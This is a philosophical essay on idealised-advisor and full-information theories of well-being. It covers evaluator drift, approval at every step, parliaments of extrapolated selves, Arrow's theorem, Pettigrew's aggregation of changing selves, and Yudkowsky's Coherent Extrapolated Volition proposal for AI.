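Yudkowsky suggests a restriction, using the example of himself addicted to heroin. If addicted, he really would think heroin was absolutely great, but he doesn't want an extrapolation of his wishes to treat this as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather it use his present values to judge the experiences his future selves might have. Those values can include some concern for whether a future self gets what he wants, so the addict's craving may carry some weight, but not necessarily as much as the addict would give it.

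The starting self can still accept many corrections, including the ones about bleach and pineapple, as long as she already wants to stay alive and enjoy her food.

She has much more trouble correcting the standards themselves. Shemmer describes a man whose hatred of gay people comes from his deepest feelings and not just from mistaken beliefs. After two weeks stuck on an island with a gay man, his informed self comes to respect gay people and wants to move to San Francisco. Most readers will agree with the informed self that the man's life would go better if he changed too. But by his present standards, the man can only conclude that the isolation drove his informed self insane.

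In both the island case and the heroin case, a powerful experience changes what someone values, he is glad of the change, and his earlier self would have been appalled. Always trusting the final self therefore means accepting both changes, and always trusting the earlier self means rejecting both. Anyone who wants to accept the island change and reject the heroin one needs to find a relevant difference between them.

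Carlsmith considers whether it matters that a process could have instilled any view or attachment equally well. If a speaker could have convinced his audience of anything, convincing them of one particular thing seems to count for little. But people would also have loved a different home town or family had they grown up in it, and few of them think this makes their attachment illegitimate.

A process can also be suspect when it changes people through its content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too can predict that he would then think the book had shown him a more compelling way to live, yet he may still not want to read it. Judging by present standards lets him refuse, but it would also let an egoist refuse a novel that would make him care about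 other people.

### Approval at every step

A theorist might avoid relying on a self so different from the woman's current one by letting her change a little at a time, with each self approving the next. When she is tired, she lets her rested self decide. Her rested self spends a week reading about the question, then perhaps a year travelling. Since each approval must come before the change, her being pleased with a step afterwards isn't enough to justify it.

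Suppose a woman gives other people's interests a weight of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they conflict with her own. She approves any change of 0.05, which seems to her like ordinary growth, but rejects any later version of herself below 0.70 as too selfish to trust. Each later version likewise approves a change of 0.05 from her own position and rejects anyone more than 0.20 below it.

| Step | Self who approves | Her successor | Lowest successor she would accept |
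|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Eight approved steps take her from 0.90 to 0.50. The original woman would have rejected the self who appears at step 5, but the woman who decides on that step is already at 0.70 and sees only a small change. The limit meant to protect her therefore falls as she changes. This might be welcome if information improved her judgment at every step, but the rule would approve the same eight steps if a clever flatterer had caused them.

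The theorist could keep the original limit and never let her fall below 0.70. Her starting self would then have a permanent veto, and the same rule would have stopped the man on the island if his change was large enough.

He could instead let each self look ahead. Suppose there are at most eight steps, a refusal ends the series, and each self approves a step only if she would accept the woman at the end. A self with four or fewer steps left approves, since the end is at most 0.20 below her, but a self with five left refuses, because the end would be 0.25 below her. A self with six left can safely take one step, because her successor will refuse the next.

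In this version, the woman at 0.90 takes three of the eight steps and stops at 0.75. With nine steps, she would take four and stop at 0.70. With ten, she wouldn't move at all, because if she took one step, her successor would take four more and end at 0.65. Looking ahead keeps her within her limit, but it makes her final values depend on how many steps the theorist happened to offer.

Paul's cases are also hard to divide into small steps. A woman can spend a weekend looking after her sister's baby, but she can't become a parent in stages and check after each one whether she still approves. She has to accept or refuse most of the change at once.

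### Advice that the actual person could accept

Shemmer lets the informed self change but limits the advice he may give. On the reading of Railton that Shemmer thinks best, the informed self imagines telling the actual man which desires he wants him to have. He may want the man to have a desire only if he could justify it to the man, or at least to someone the man has good reason to trust. Without some such limit, the informed self might want the man to wake up with a desire unconnected to anything he had wanted before. Shemmer thinks this would be unreasonable to want for anyone, and that advice becomes an imposition when nobody could justify it to its recipient.

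An informed self can easily justify a warning that there is petrol in a man's gin glass, because the man would rather not die and somebody can test the liquid. But if a man has eaten only chocolate ice cream and his informed self prefers vanilla, Shemmer thinks the informed self has no justification to offer. Tasting vanilla caused the informed self to prefer it, but this doesn't link vanilla to anything the actual man already wants. A theorist could say that the man wants pleasure, but Shemmer replies that desire-based theories were meant to explain what pleasure and well-being are. And if the informed self promises a delight that the man has felt before, nobody can check that the two delights feel the same.

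The limit gives an odd result for a man who is in the mood for an action film and wants to see the latest Bond. His informed self has seen it and had a terrible time, though there was nothing wrong with it as an action film. The actual man would have loved a good drama. Most people would say that the drama was better for him, but on this account his informed self could not reasonably want him to want it. Shemmer concludes that we have to give up either the only coherent version of Railton's view or some of our ordinary judgments about well-being.

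He may be too strict about the film. If the informed self had correctly predicted how the man would react to the last fifty films, its prediction would be good evidence of how he would react to the fifty-first, even if nobody could compare their private feelings. The man also presumably wants to leave the cinema glad that he went, and the advice can appeal to that desire.

A record of good predictions would help much less with the man who hates gay people. It could convince him that the island would change him, but he already believes and fears that. Shemmer also describes the reverse case, in which a liberal gay man's informed self has become a homophobe and wants him to start changing his desires. The limit blocks this advice, as most people would hope, but it also blocks the advice from the island on the same grounds.

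### Living with shifting perspectives

A person may not need one settled outlook from which to judge her whole life. In *Wisdom and Perspective*, Tiberius (2005) argues that a good life requires shifts between outlooks. Her main example comes from Ann Patchett's novel *Bel Canto*, in which a vice president, Ruben Iglesias, spends months as a hostage in his own mansion. When his captors finally let him into the garden, he puts his face into the flowers and resolves to pay attention to his plants if he survives. Tiberius thinks the change does him good, though she doesn't think he should stay absorbed in flowers once he is helping to run the country again.

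Tiberius calls the outlook of someone absorbed in an activity or a relationship a practical perspective. While a person is in one, certain values guide her, and she doesn't question them. In reflection, she steps back and asks whether her values are justified. Tiberius argues that nobody can do both fully at once. She borrows Railton's example of Juan, who believes he should do whatever has the best consequences but spends money on a flight to see his depressed wife instead of giving it to Oxfam. If he were always checking whether his marriage was morally defensible, he would lose much of what makes the marriage valuable.

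Tiberius doubts that unlimited attention, which a theorist might attribute to an ideal advisor in reply, would be an improvement. She asks whether a rock climber would be better off if she could climb while writing a shopping list, planning her garden and reflecting on the meaning of life. The climber would miss being absorbed in the climb, and so miss some of what climbing could teach her about what is worth doing. Tiberius therefore thinks that people have to learn from these absorbed periods when they reflect, and can't simply use reflection to plan them in advance. A person still needs a conception of a good life, but it has to stay flexible.

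Knowing when to shift perspective takes wisdom, and a person can't always work it out from her conception of a good life, because she would already have to be reflecting to consult it. Tiberius's example is Gus, who worries so much about his dog Max that he gets nothing done at work and turns down invitations he would like to accept. If he is wise, he will realize that he has become obsessive. He can notice this without stepping back to examine his whole life, because he still cares a little about his work and his friends.

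This describes well how sensible people manage, and it suggests one difference between the island and the heroin. An addiction may suppress the other concerns that could have made the addict wary of it, while the man on the island might keep all his old concerns except the hatred. But the altruist who reads the egoist novel might also remember why he used to care about other people, and no longer find those reasons convincing.

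Most of Tiberius's shifts are also easy to reverse. Iglesias can go back to his office, and Juan can return to thinking about Oxfam when his wife is better. Someone who becomes a parent usually can't go back to seeing things as she did before. Tiberius says that a wise person shifts for the right reasons, that her sense of those reasons must at some point rest on a reflective conception of a good life, and that experience revises that conception. Someone can live well with this back and forth, but it gives a theorist no point at which to stop and ask for the verdict that defines that person's good.

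### Who chooses the procedure?

The woman could choose the rule herself. She might trust her final self about food, her starting self about loyalty to her friends, and a series of small steps about everything else. Carlsmith argues that her present attitudes may not pick out one idealisation, and that it would be hard to justify relying on them even if they did.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose instruction to maximise paperclips is written in a particular place in its program. Clippy's makers could give it more knowledge and intelligence and then check that the instruction hadn't changed. But they would hardly need to idealise Clippy to learn its values, since they could read the instruction. He assumes that people have no such place in their heads, only a tangle of wishes, habits and beliefs. Idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into a definite set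 of values, so the theorist can't first identify a person's values and then require the procedure to preserve them.

A person's attitudes about how to reflect can be as unsettled as her other attitudes. She may want to become both more consistent and more open to experience, and have no view about which matters more. How she would choose to reflect might also depend on the weather, what she ate for breakfast or which books she read first. Someone could ask her which of these choices best represents her, but her answer might depend on the same circumstances.

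Even if her attitudes do agree on one procedure, Carlsmith asks why her attitudes about procedures should outrank her attitudes about outcomes. He imagines Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but both desires are Harriet's, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't obviously give it more authority. It is easy to side with the wish because the other desire is cruel, and that is a judgment about the outcome. If Harriet instead loved her brother and wished she didn't, fewer people would think her ideal self should stop loving him.

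A similar question arises about consistency. A woman who values it may have to give up some of her other values to achieve it, but consistency is itself one of her values. Carlsmith thinks more can be said for giving it a special place, though he doesn't make that case.

Unlike other attitudes, attitudes about procedure concern what to do when wishes conflict. This is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't make them final. If a woman learns that her favourite method of reflection would end with her abandoning her oldest friend, she can reasonably take this as evidence against the method. A theorist who lets the method settle everything must say that she can be wrong about her friend but not about the method. Also, some people would choose methods that locked in their present beliefs and kept them permanently ignorant.

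The theorist might reply that people wouldn't choose such methods if they were better informed. But then the theorist needs an informed self to choose the procedure that produces the informed self. Carlsmith compares this with telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to use the best one. The theorist could instead choose a stopping point, such as what ten copies of a person would conclude after thinking for a thousand years, but Carlsmith sees no reason not to ask for a hundred copies and a billion years.

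Carlsmith still thinks that some choices would be mistakes. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend its resources on eating as many bricks as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if those versions disagree about much else. Where they disagree, he treats them as possible advisors and thinks he must decide how far to listen to each. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure leads to it.

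On this view, the answer to Rosati's question about authority is simply that the advisor has whatever authority the actual person chooses to give her. A full-information theorist can't easily accept this, because if the woman may hear the verdict and reasonably reject it, the verdict alone can't be what makes a life good for her. She also has to choose without a further standard for judging whether she has chosen well. Carlsmith expects that such a choice can differ from an arbitrary pick between two things she doesn't care about, but admits he has no worked-out account of how.

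## Can several extrapolated selves be combined into one verdict?

Carlsmith lets a person decide how much to listen to each of her idealised versions, but an AI that has to act on her values needs a more definite rule. In their LessWrong post on Sobel's objections and CEV, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (posting as crazy88) propose letting the versions vote.

### A parliament of one person

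In one model of personal CEV, a computer simulates many versions of the same person, which start from different times in her life and develop along different paths. One might be the woman at twenty after ten more years of climbing, and another the woman at sixty after ten years in a convent. Some then get seats in a parliament, where they vote on the choices she faces and trade with one another. The result is the AI's estimate of what she values.

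The idea comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. Nick Bostrom suggested giving each theory a number of delegates in proportion to its probability, then letting the delegates bargain and vote. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum post that quotes his description, calls the model under-specified. The version for one person is also under-specified, since Muehlhauser and Williamson don't say which voting rule the members use or what they may trade.

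They claim that the parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections. It lets a person's many idealised selves reach one decision, and it avoids both objections to the amnesia model because no member has to forget a life and then recover it. They concede that Sobel's worry about an advisor who thinks her actual self better off dead still seems to apply, since members who have known far better lives might all share that bias.

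The claim about amnesia is correct. But if some lives have to be lived before anyone can judge them, no member can compare her own life with all the others, and she may value parts of it too highly or not enough. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit this. They think it might defeat a definition of a person's good, but not necessarily an estimate, which only needs members who know enough between them. The members could also describe their lives to one another. But the surgeon would then know the convent only from a report, and if the report moved her so much that she began to judge as a nun does, the parliament would no longer have a member who judges as a surgeon does.

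### Who gets a seat?

Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, randomly choosing which extrapolated selves vote might lead to "a vote by the mad". The choice of which sane selves vote can matter just as much.

The woman in the earlier example goes climbing and stays at the cottage, and ends up preferring whichever she did last. If the designers simulate a hundred versions of her, from many different ages, and sixty visit the cottage last, the parliament will vote 60 to 40 for the quiet life. If sixty went climbing last instead, adventure would win by the same margin. The members' ages make no difference, so the vote reflects only how often the designers chose each order. Milder experiences would leave more of each member's original taste in place, but the choice of paths would still affect any close vote.

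Even if we simulated every path, someone would still have to decide which ones count as different. If ten versions of a person entered ten very similar convents, they could get ten votes or share one.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) answers this problem for moral theories by giving each theory seats in proportion to one's confidence in it. Someone who is 90 percent confident in utilitarianism gives it 90 seats out of a hundred. If she then divides it into ten equally plausible varieties, each gets nine seats, and utilitarians still have 90. There are no such probabilities for the nun and the surgeon. If what a person's informed selves want defines her good, there is no independent fact about which of them is right. If their wishes are only evidence of her good, the designers could give more seats to more reliable versions, but they would first need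 some idea of what a reliable version gets right.

### When the majority has no favourite

Suppose the parliament has three members, each a version of the woman at a different age. They rank the lives of a surgeon, a shepherd and a nun.

| Age of the version | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty | Surgeon | Shepherd | Nun |
| Forty | Shepherd | Nun | Surgeon |
| Sixty | Nun | Surgeon | Shepherd |

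The versions aged twenty and sixty prefer surgery to shepherding, so surgery wins two to one. Shepherding beats the convent, and the convent beats surgery, by the same margin.

Comparing lives in pairs could also produce a circle, but in that case each evaluator knew only two of the lives. Here every member may know all three, and every member's ranking is consistent. More information won't remove the circle unless it changes what one of the members wants.

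The order of the votes can now decide the result. If the parliament first votes between surgery and shepherding, surgery wins and then loses to the convent. If it starts with shepherding and the convent, the final winner is surgery, and if it starts with the convent and surgery, the final winner is shepherding. Even if no member's view depended on the route by which she reached it, the advice the woman receives would still depend on the order in which the chair took the votes.

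Newberry and Ord give the same example with three moral theories and call the problem it shows a major theoretical defect. They suggest a voting method in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If each version of the woman votes for her favourite life, each of the three lives has a one in three chance of winning. This is fair to the versions, but it gives the woman no reason to enter a convent rather than a medical school.

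The method works better when the versions can find a compromise. Suppose each version gives her favourite life 10, her second choice 5 and her last choice 0. A draw among the three lives is then worth 5 to each version. If each gives 7 to the life of a country doctor who keeps a few sheep and spends part of every winter on retreat, all three will prefer it to the draw. This doesn't require comparing one version's scores with another's.

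Trading can help in the same way. Suppose one version strongly wants children and slightly prefers the country, while another strongly wants to live in the city and slightly prefers not to have children. If they toss a coin for each question, they may end up childless in the country, though both would prefer a family in the city. If they trade instead, they can agree on a family in the city, which gives each what she cares about most.

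But the result depends on what happens if they can't agree. Suppose the woman is already in the convent and will stay there unless all three versions agree that she should leave. The version aged sixty gets 10 from the convent and only 7 from the country doctor's life, so she has no reason to agree to leave. This fallback changes the verdict even though all three versions have the same preferences as before.

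Newberry and Ord would let the delegates bargain as if a random draw would decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes would win, so that a very unpopular option couldn't win by chance. They can stipulate that the delegates don't know about the change. This might suit an AI's imperfect simulations, but a fully informed version of the woman would presumably know how her parliament works.

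The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all problems of this kind. With three or more options, no method of combining the members' rankings into one consistent group ranking can satisfy all three of these conditions. If every member prefers one option to another, the group must too. No member may be a dictator, meaning someone whose ranking always becomes the group's. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two.

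Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a "corporate entity" made up of her past, present and possible future selves, and applies these conditions to those selves. He is willing to give up Arrow's last condition. If a self ranks three other careers between police officer and librarian, that is some evidence that she strongly prefers one to the other. The Borda count uses this evidence by giving an option more points the higher each self ranks it.

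Voters can manipulate a Borda count by lying about their rankings. Selves can't do this if the theorist uses their true rankings, but Pettigrew notes that the present self might change her true ranking instead. In his example, someone now ranks police officer first and librarian second out of five careers, while both of her possible future selves rank librarian first. Librarian wins by 4.5 points to 4.25. If she can teach herself to dislike books so much that she ranks librarian last, its score drops to 3 and police officer wins. She would be causing evaluator drift on purpose to outvote her later selves.

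Rankings are also a poor guide to how strongly a self prefers one career to another, since she may love her top five almost equally. Pettigrew therefore combines the strengths of the selves' preferences directly.

### Adding up what the selves want

Suppose the woman at twenty gives life A a score of 10 and life B a score of 0, while at sixty she gives A 0 and B 6. Adding the scores gives A 10 and B 6, so A wins. Doubling the scores she gives at sixty raises B's total to 12, so B wins. If she instead scores her worst life 0 and her best life 1 at both ages, A and B tie.

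| How the theorist sets the scales | Total for A | Total for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10 | 6 | A wins |
| Older woman's scores doubled | 10 | 12 | B wins |
| Both scales run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Neither woman has changed what she wants. The usual way to measure strength of preference is to give a person's worst outcome one number and her best outcome a higher one, then place the others by asking about gambles. If she is indifferent between a particular life and a fifty-fifty chance of the best or worst outcome, that life's number is halfway between the other two. The two end numbers are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. So the method can compare how strongly the older woman prefers B to A with how strongly she holds her other preferences, but it can't show whether she wants B more than the younger woman wants A.

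Gibbard finds this difficulty within one person as much as between people. Being the same person helps a little, because the woman at sixty may remember how badly she wanted to climb at twenty. But versions of her on different paths don't remember each other's lives.

John Harsanyi suggested putting different people on one scale by asking someone who knows them well whether she would rather be one of them in one situation or the other in another. Pettigrew considers using the same test for different selves. A woman would have to judge whether it is worse to be her present self and lose her job or to be a parent whose child loses a job. Pettigrew doubts that people can judge this accurately in the cases that matter most, such as becoming a parent. Someone who could accurately take on the outlooks of the nun and the surgeon, and then choose between them, would be very close to the evaluator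 that the parliament was meant to replace.

The rule that every scale runs from 0 to 1 gives each self an equal say, which seems fair, but it always produces a tie when two selves disagree about only two lives. Adding another life to the list can also change how the first two rank. Suppose the older woman starts to dream of a life on Mars, which she would give 12 and the younger woman would give 0. The older woman's score for B falls from 1 to 0.5, so A now beats B by 1 to 0.5, although neither woman has changed her opinion of A or B. Pettigrew imagines a man who keeps thinking up more horrible tortures. Each becomes his new worst outcome, so his score for a lemon ice cream keeps rising, though it is hard to believe that the ice cream becomes any more valuable to him.

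Pettigrew thinks a related method, matching an interval on one self's scale with an interval on another's, will work for the selves of one person. Matching one interval would be enough to settle the dispute over A and B. If the difference between a good and a bad night's sleep matters equally to both women, and each scores it at 1 point, the original scores are already on the same scale and A wins. But ten years of night prayers may have taught the older woman not to mind losing sleep. The theorist would then need to know whether the difference still matters as much to her as to the younger woman before using it to match the scales.

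Pettigrew uses the case of Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and the police, to show how much can depend on the scale. She now gives conservation 5 and the police 3, because she likes to direct her own work. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and give the police 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. Let *w* be the weight of her present self, with the rest going to her future self and none to her past self. The police then score 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*), and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if *w* is less than 5/7, or about 71 percent.

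This calculation assumes that all the scores are on one scale. If the future officer's 10 should have been 20, Aneri should join the police as long as *w* is less than 15/17, or about 88 percent. If it should have been 5, she should join only if her present self has no weight at all. So even a theorist who knew exactly how much weight each self deserved might give her the wrong advice.

Pettigrew's method also differs from a parliament because it counts the future officer's opinion only when evaluating the future in which she exists. In a parliament, Aneri's present self, the future officer and the future conservation worker would all vote on both careers. Two of the three prefer conservation, so it would win a simple vote. If the members added their scores, a police career would win by 16 to 11, since the future officer would give conservation only 1.

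Unlike adding scores, a parliament gives a member no extra weight for wanting something desperately. Newberry and Ord make this point about moral theories that treat every choice as enormously important. If scores were added, such a theory could dominate even if it were very unlikely to be true. Among the extrapolated selves, Yudkowsky's heroin addict poses the same danger, because his craving could outweigh everyone else's interests in a sum. A parliament would limit his influence, but it would also limit the influence of a self who had discovered something that really was that important.

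*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, develops another kind of bargaining, designed to support dividing resources among moral theories in proportion to their probabilities. It suits a philanthropist, who can give 30 percent of her money to the charity that one theory favours and the rest to others. A woman could also divide her savings among the causes her extrapolated selves favour. But a third of a medical career may be no use to her surgeon self, and if she leaves the convent for the hospital after fifteen years, she won't have had the life her nun self wanted.

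### Counting only what every self accepts

A theorist could instead say that one life is better for a person than another only if all her informed selves prefer it. If they disagree, the lives would have no ranking.

This view avoids the voting circle. If every self prefers surgery to shepherding, and shepherding to the convent, then every self with consistent preferences also prefers surgery to the convent. The verdict stays the same if one self's scale is doubled, or if there are ten identical nuns instead of one. The view also satisfies all three of Arrow's conditions, which is possible because it doesn't rank every pair of lives. Sobel's bitter advisor alone can't establish that the actual woman would be better off dead, since any other version who thinks her life is worth living can block that verdict.

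Requiring all the versions to agree leaves the surgeon, the shepherd and the nun unranked, because the three versions don't agree about any pair. Consulting more versions is likely to leave more pairs unranked. If the versions' rankings were unrelated, three of them would agree about a given pair a quarter of the time, and ten would agree once in 512. Real versions of one person agree much more often than that, especially about avoiding torture and untreated illness, but few people need an ideal advisor to tell them to avoid those.

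The choice of members matters here too. One mad member would rarely change the outcome in a parliament of a thousand, but if only unanimous verdicts count, she can block every verdict she disagrees with. The theorist will then be tempted to exclude her because he already knows which verdict he wants.

Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, reaches a similar position by considering Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child and will be happy with either choice. He sets aside her present preferences because she is asking on behalf of her future self, and he finds no way to choose between her two possible future selves.

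One suggestion is to choose the life that better satisfies the preferences she will have in it. Baumann replies that each future self measures her satisfaction against a different range of options. Comparing their levels of satisfaction would be like calling Jill a better athlete than Jo because Jill came second in the high jump and Jo came third in the marathon. He argues that comparing their happiness doesn't solve the problem either, because one self may be capable of greater happiness or notice finer differences in it, and the two may have different standards for a good life.

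Baumann concludes that Simone's two futures are probably incomparable, or that it is indeterminate which is better. He considers Ruth Chang's proposal that two options can be on a par, which is different from being equally good, but thinks this wouldn't determine what Simone should do. He doesn't claim to have proved that no rational choice is possible. He also accepts that people can compare a good future with a bad one, such as an ordinary civilian life with a miserable career in the Foreign Legion.

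That last concession may support more comparisons than Baumann wants. If a theorist can tell that one future self's misery is worse than another's contentment, the two selves' scales can't be completely unrelated. In the case of the women aged twenty and sixty, A wins unless the theorist multiplies the older woman's scores by at least 5/3. If what he knows about the women puts the right multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5, he can conclude that A is better even though they disagree. Baumann could fairly answer that nobody has shown how to find even these rough limits for two happy lives. But if someone can find them, accepting only unanimous verdicts would be wasteful.

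Unranked lives can also cause trouble when a person makes several choices in a row. Suppose all the woman's selves prefer a surgeon's life with an extra week of holiday to the same life without it, but disagree about whether either is better than the convent. She gives up the better surgical post to enter the convent, then leaves the convent for the worse post. Each move is allowed because her selves disagree about it, yet she ends up with a life that all of them consider worse than her first. She can avoid this by remembering what she has already given up, but the unanimity view would need an extra rule requiring her to do so.

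Even a unanimous verdict may be mistaken when the selves have different beliefs. Pettigrew describes a couple, Isaak and Jeremy, choosing between two restaurants, Silvio's and Thai Garden. Isaak would love the green chicken curry at Thai Garden but thinks there is a 10 percent chance it is on the menu. Jeremy thinks the chance is 90 percent but doesn't care much for the curry. Given the example's numbers, both prefer Silvio's. But if they average their beliefs and their tastes with equal weight, Thai Garden scores 4 and Silvio's 2.5.

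Unlike selves who know all the facts, the members of the personal parliament can agree partly because some of them are mistaken, since each knows only what she learned on her own path. They might all advise the woman against becoming a surgeon, one because she hates hospitals and another because she wrongly believes that surgeons never see their children.

### A perspective or only a rule?

The majority in the voting circle can't be a single coherent perspective, although each of the three members has one.

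A weighted sum does better because it always ranks the lives consistently, but the ranking may not match how any of the selves sees them.

Pettigrew would say that the combined verdict belongs to the person because she is the group of selves. He again treats himself as a collective of selves with different values in a later discussion of whether to adopt a child. This view is plausible for selves who share one life. The woman at twenty and her older self, for example, must each live with what the other chooses or becomes. The view is less plausible for the parliament, most of whose members are on paths the woman will never take. If she doesn't enter the convent, the nun will never exist, and it isn't obvious why the woman should regard the nun as part of herself.

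The woman could still use the parliament to make decisions. Newberry and Ord argue that their parliament may be useful as a decision procedure even if another theory better explains what makes a choice right. Muehlhauser and Williamson similarly say that they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliaments had decided. That is reasonable, since a person would probably learn something from the considered opinions of a hundred versions of herself. But on a full-information account, the verdict has to be what makes a life good for her, and a fair procedure for settling a disagreement doesn't obviously produce such a verdict.

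Suppose the parliament settles on the country doctor's life and the woman asks why it would be good for her. One member mentions the patients, another the sheep, and another the winter retreats. Each member would also have preferred some other life, and the woman has nobody else in the parliament to ask.

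## What do proposals for extrapolating human values in AI do about the problem?

Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament extrapolates one person, whereas Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) proposes extrapolating all of humanity and having an AI act on the wishes that people turn out to share. Yudkowsky expected that a person could grow up into any of several different people, and much of his proposal deals with what the AI should do about that.

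### What Fred would want

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. The version of Fred who would ask for box B differs from him by one belief.

Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what code he would want for a powerful AI. Before he could answer, Fred would need years of teaching and would have to settle moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether the present Fred would recognise any of those future Freds.

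The evaluator in CEV is therefore a whole population, and the AI models it in as much detail as necessary. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky illustrates what the AI is trying to approximate by imagining inserting new knowledge into someone's mind, having her think for a year, and seeing what her opinions are after fifty years of growing up, but he doesn't specify which knowledge she gets first.

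The third condition allows a person's standards to change. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but that he also believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

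This answer depends on a wish that Fred already has. The man in Shemmer's example, who comes to respect gay people after two weeks on an island, had no wish to lose his hatred beforehand. His wish to be a better person might even have led him to hold on to it. If CEV changes him, it has to do so through new knowledge or through growing up with other people.

### Spread, muddle and distance

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI tracks three quantities. Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, as when there is a 30 percent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much a person's wishes conflict, as when she won't want the banana if she gets it but will complain if she doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self, and how shaky the steps were that led to it.

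The woman who is undecided between adventure and quiet has a lot of spread, since she ends at 0.375 if she goes climbing first and 0.625 if she goes to the cottage first. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where a future depends on decisions people haven't made, so it would presumably let her decide for herself. This seems better than settling the matter by a vote among her possible selves.

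However, the AI notices the spread only if it tries both orders, and it also has to decide how likely each order is. There may be no fact about how likely the woman is to learn about the mountains first, because nobody is actually going to learn everything the AI knows. A 30 percent chance of wanting a banana, by contrast, is an ordinary forecast about tomorrow. If the AI runs nine out of ten extrapolations with the cottage last, the woman's wish for a quiet life will look quite predictable.

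Leaving options open is also impossible in some cases. Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating only what is in a six-month-old's mind might produce a sort of super-infant, because the baby has no wish to become an ordinary adult. Her parents want her to grow up human, but that wish is not in her mind. The AI can't wait for her to decide, because she will be able to decide only after she has grown up in one way or another. Yudkowsky would let everyone else's extrapolated wishes count, so other people would choose her path.

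For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. The strength and clarity of a preference matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, confused preference of 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent.

Yudkowsky also asks for more agreement for the AI to bring something about than for it to prevent something. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80 percent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He doesn't think the AI should then fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

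This is a sensible precaution against evaluator drift because it makes it hard for selves who have changed beyond recognition to impose their new enthusiasms, but it still lets them impose their new dislikes. If the same distant selves had come to abhor cheesecake, their objection would count for more than their enthusiasm did, though we would understand it no better.

### How far the evaluator may move

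A critic asked Yudkowsky why the AI shouldn't follow the wisest people. He replied that the AI can find out what counts as wise only by starting from people's present judgment. It can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more, then ask those wiser selves for a better definition, and repeat this until the answer stops changing, while tracking the growing distance from their present judgment.

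Keeping a running total helps with the problem of approval at every step. The woman who went from 0.90 to 0.50 in eight small steps saw a change of only 0.05 each time, but an AI that added up the steps would register the total change of 0.40.

In Yudkowsky's sense, a wish is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, and at a medium distance if she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. This isn't quite the same as the size of the change. Carlsmith's altruist could spend a weekend reading the novel that turns its readers into egoists, and egoism would then seem obvious to him, so the distance would be medium at most. A clever flatterer could also keep the distance short by explaining things well.

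Yudkowsky also changed his mind about these safeguards while he was writing. He began to think the rules about coherence and influence might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, because people would have to compromise even on removing the need to compromise. He decided that the rules might belong in the world people ended up choosing rather than in the starting process, and that a strong enough agreement should perhaps be able to rewrite that process completely. This would make a bad rule easier to correct, but it would also let selves who had already drifted remove the rules meant to limit drift.

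### When the wishes do not agree

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI must not force people's wishes to agree. He accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and if so, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. But he expects more agreement than current politics suggests, because some disputes rest on factual mistakes and others on hatreds that people would rather not have. He also points out that the wishes of people who love everyone add up, while the wishes of groups who hate each other cancel out.

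Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), give the example of Johnny, who wants to worship Jesus, and Abir, who wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists, their desires might converge to some degree. If they did learn this, they would stop disagreeing about whom to worship, but they might still disagree about what to do with their lives instead.

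If the first attempt produces no agreement, Yudkowsky would allow a limited search. The AI could extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without running into objections from more distant selves. If that failed, it could try one other order of evaluation, and if that failed too, it should give up. He restricts the search so that the AI doesn't try every possible order until one happens to give an answer.

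Because the search stops at the first agreement it finds, it can miss an equally complete agreement on the opposite verdict. The woman at twenty and the woman at sixty both preferred the quiet life after climbing and then visiting the cottage. If both visit the cottage first, their weights on adventure end up at 0.725 and 0.525, so both prefer adventure. An AI that tried climbing first would stop before trying the other order. The holidays are only an analogy, since Yudkowsky's two orders concern how the AI evaluates people's wishes, but the same thing could happen with his orders.

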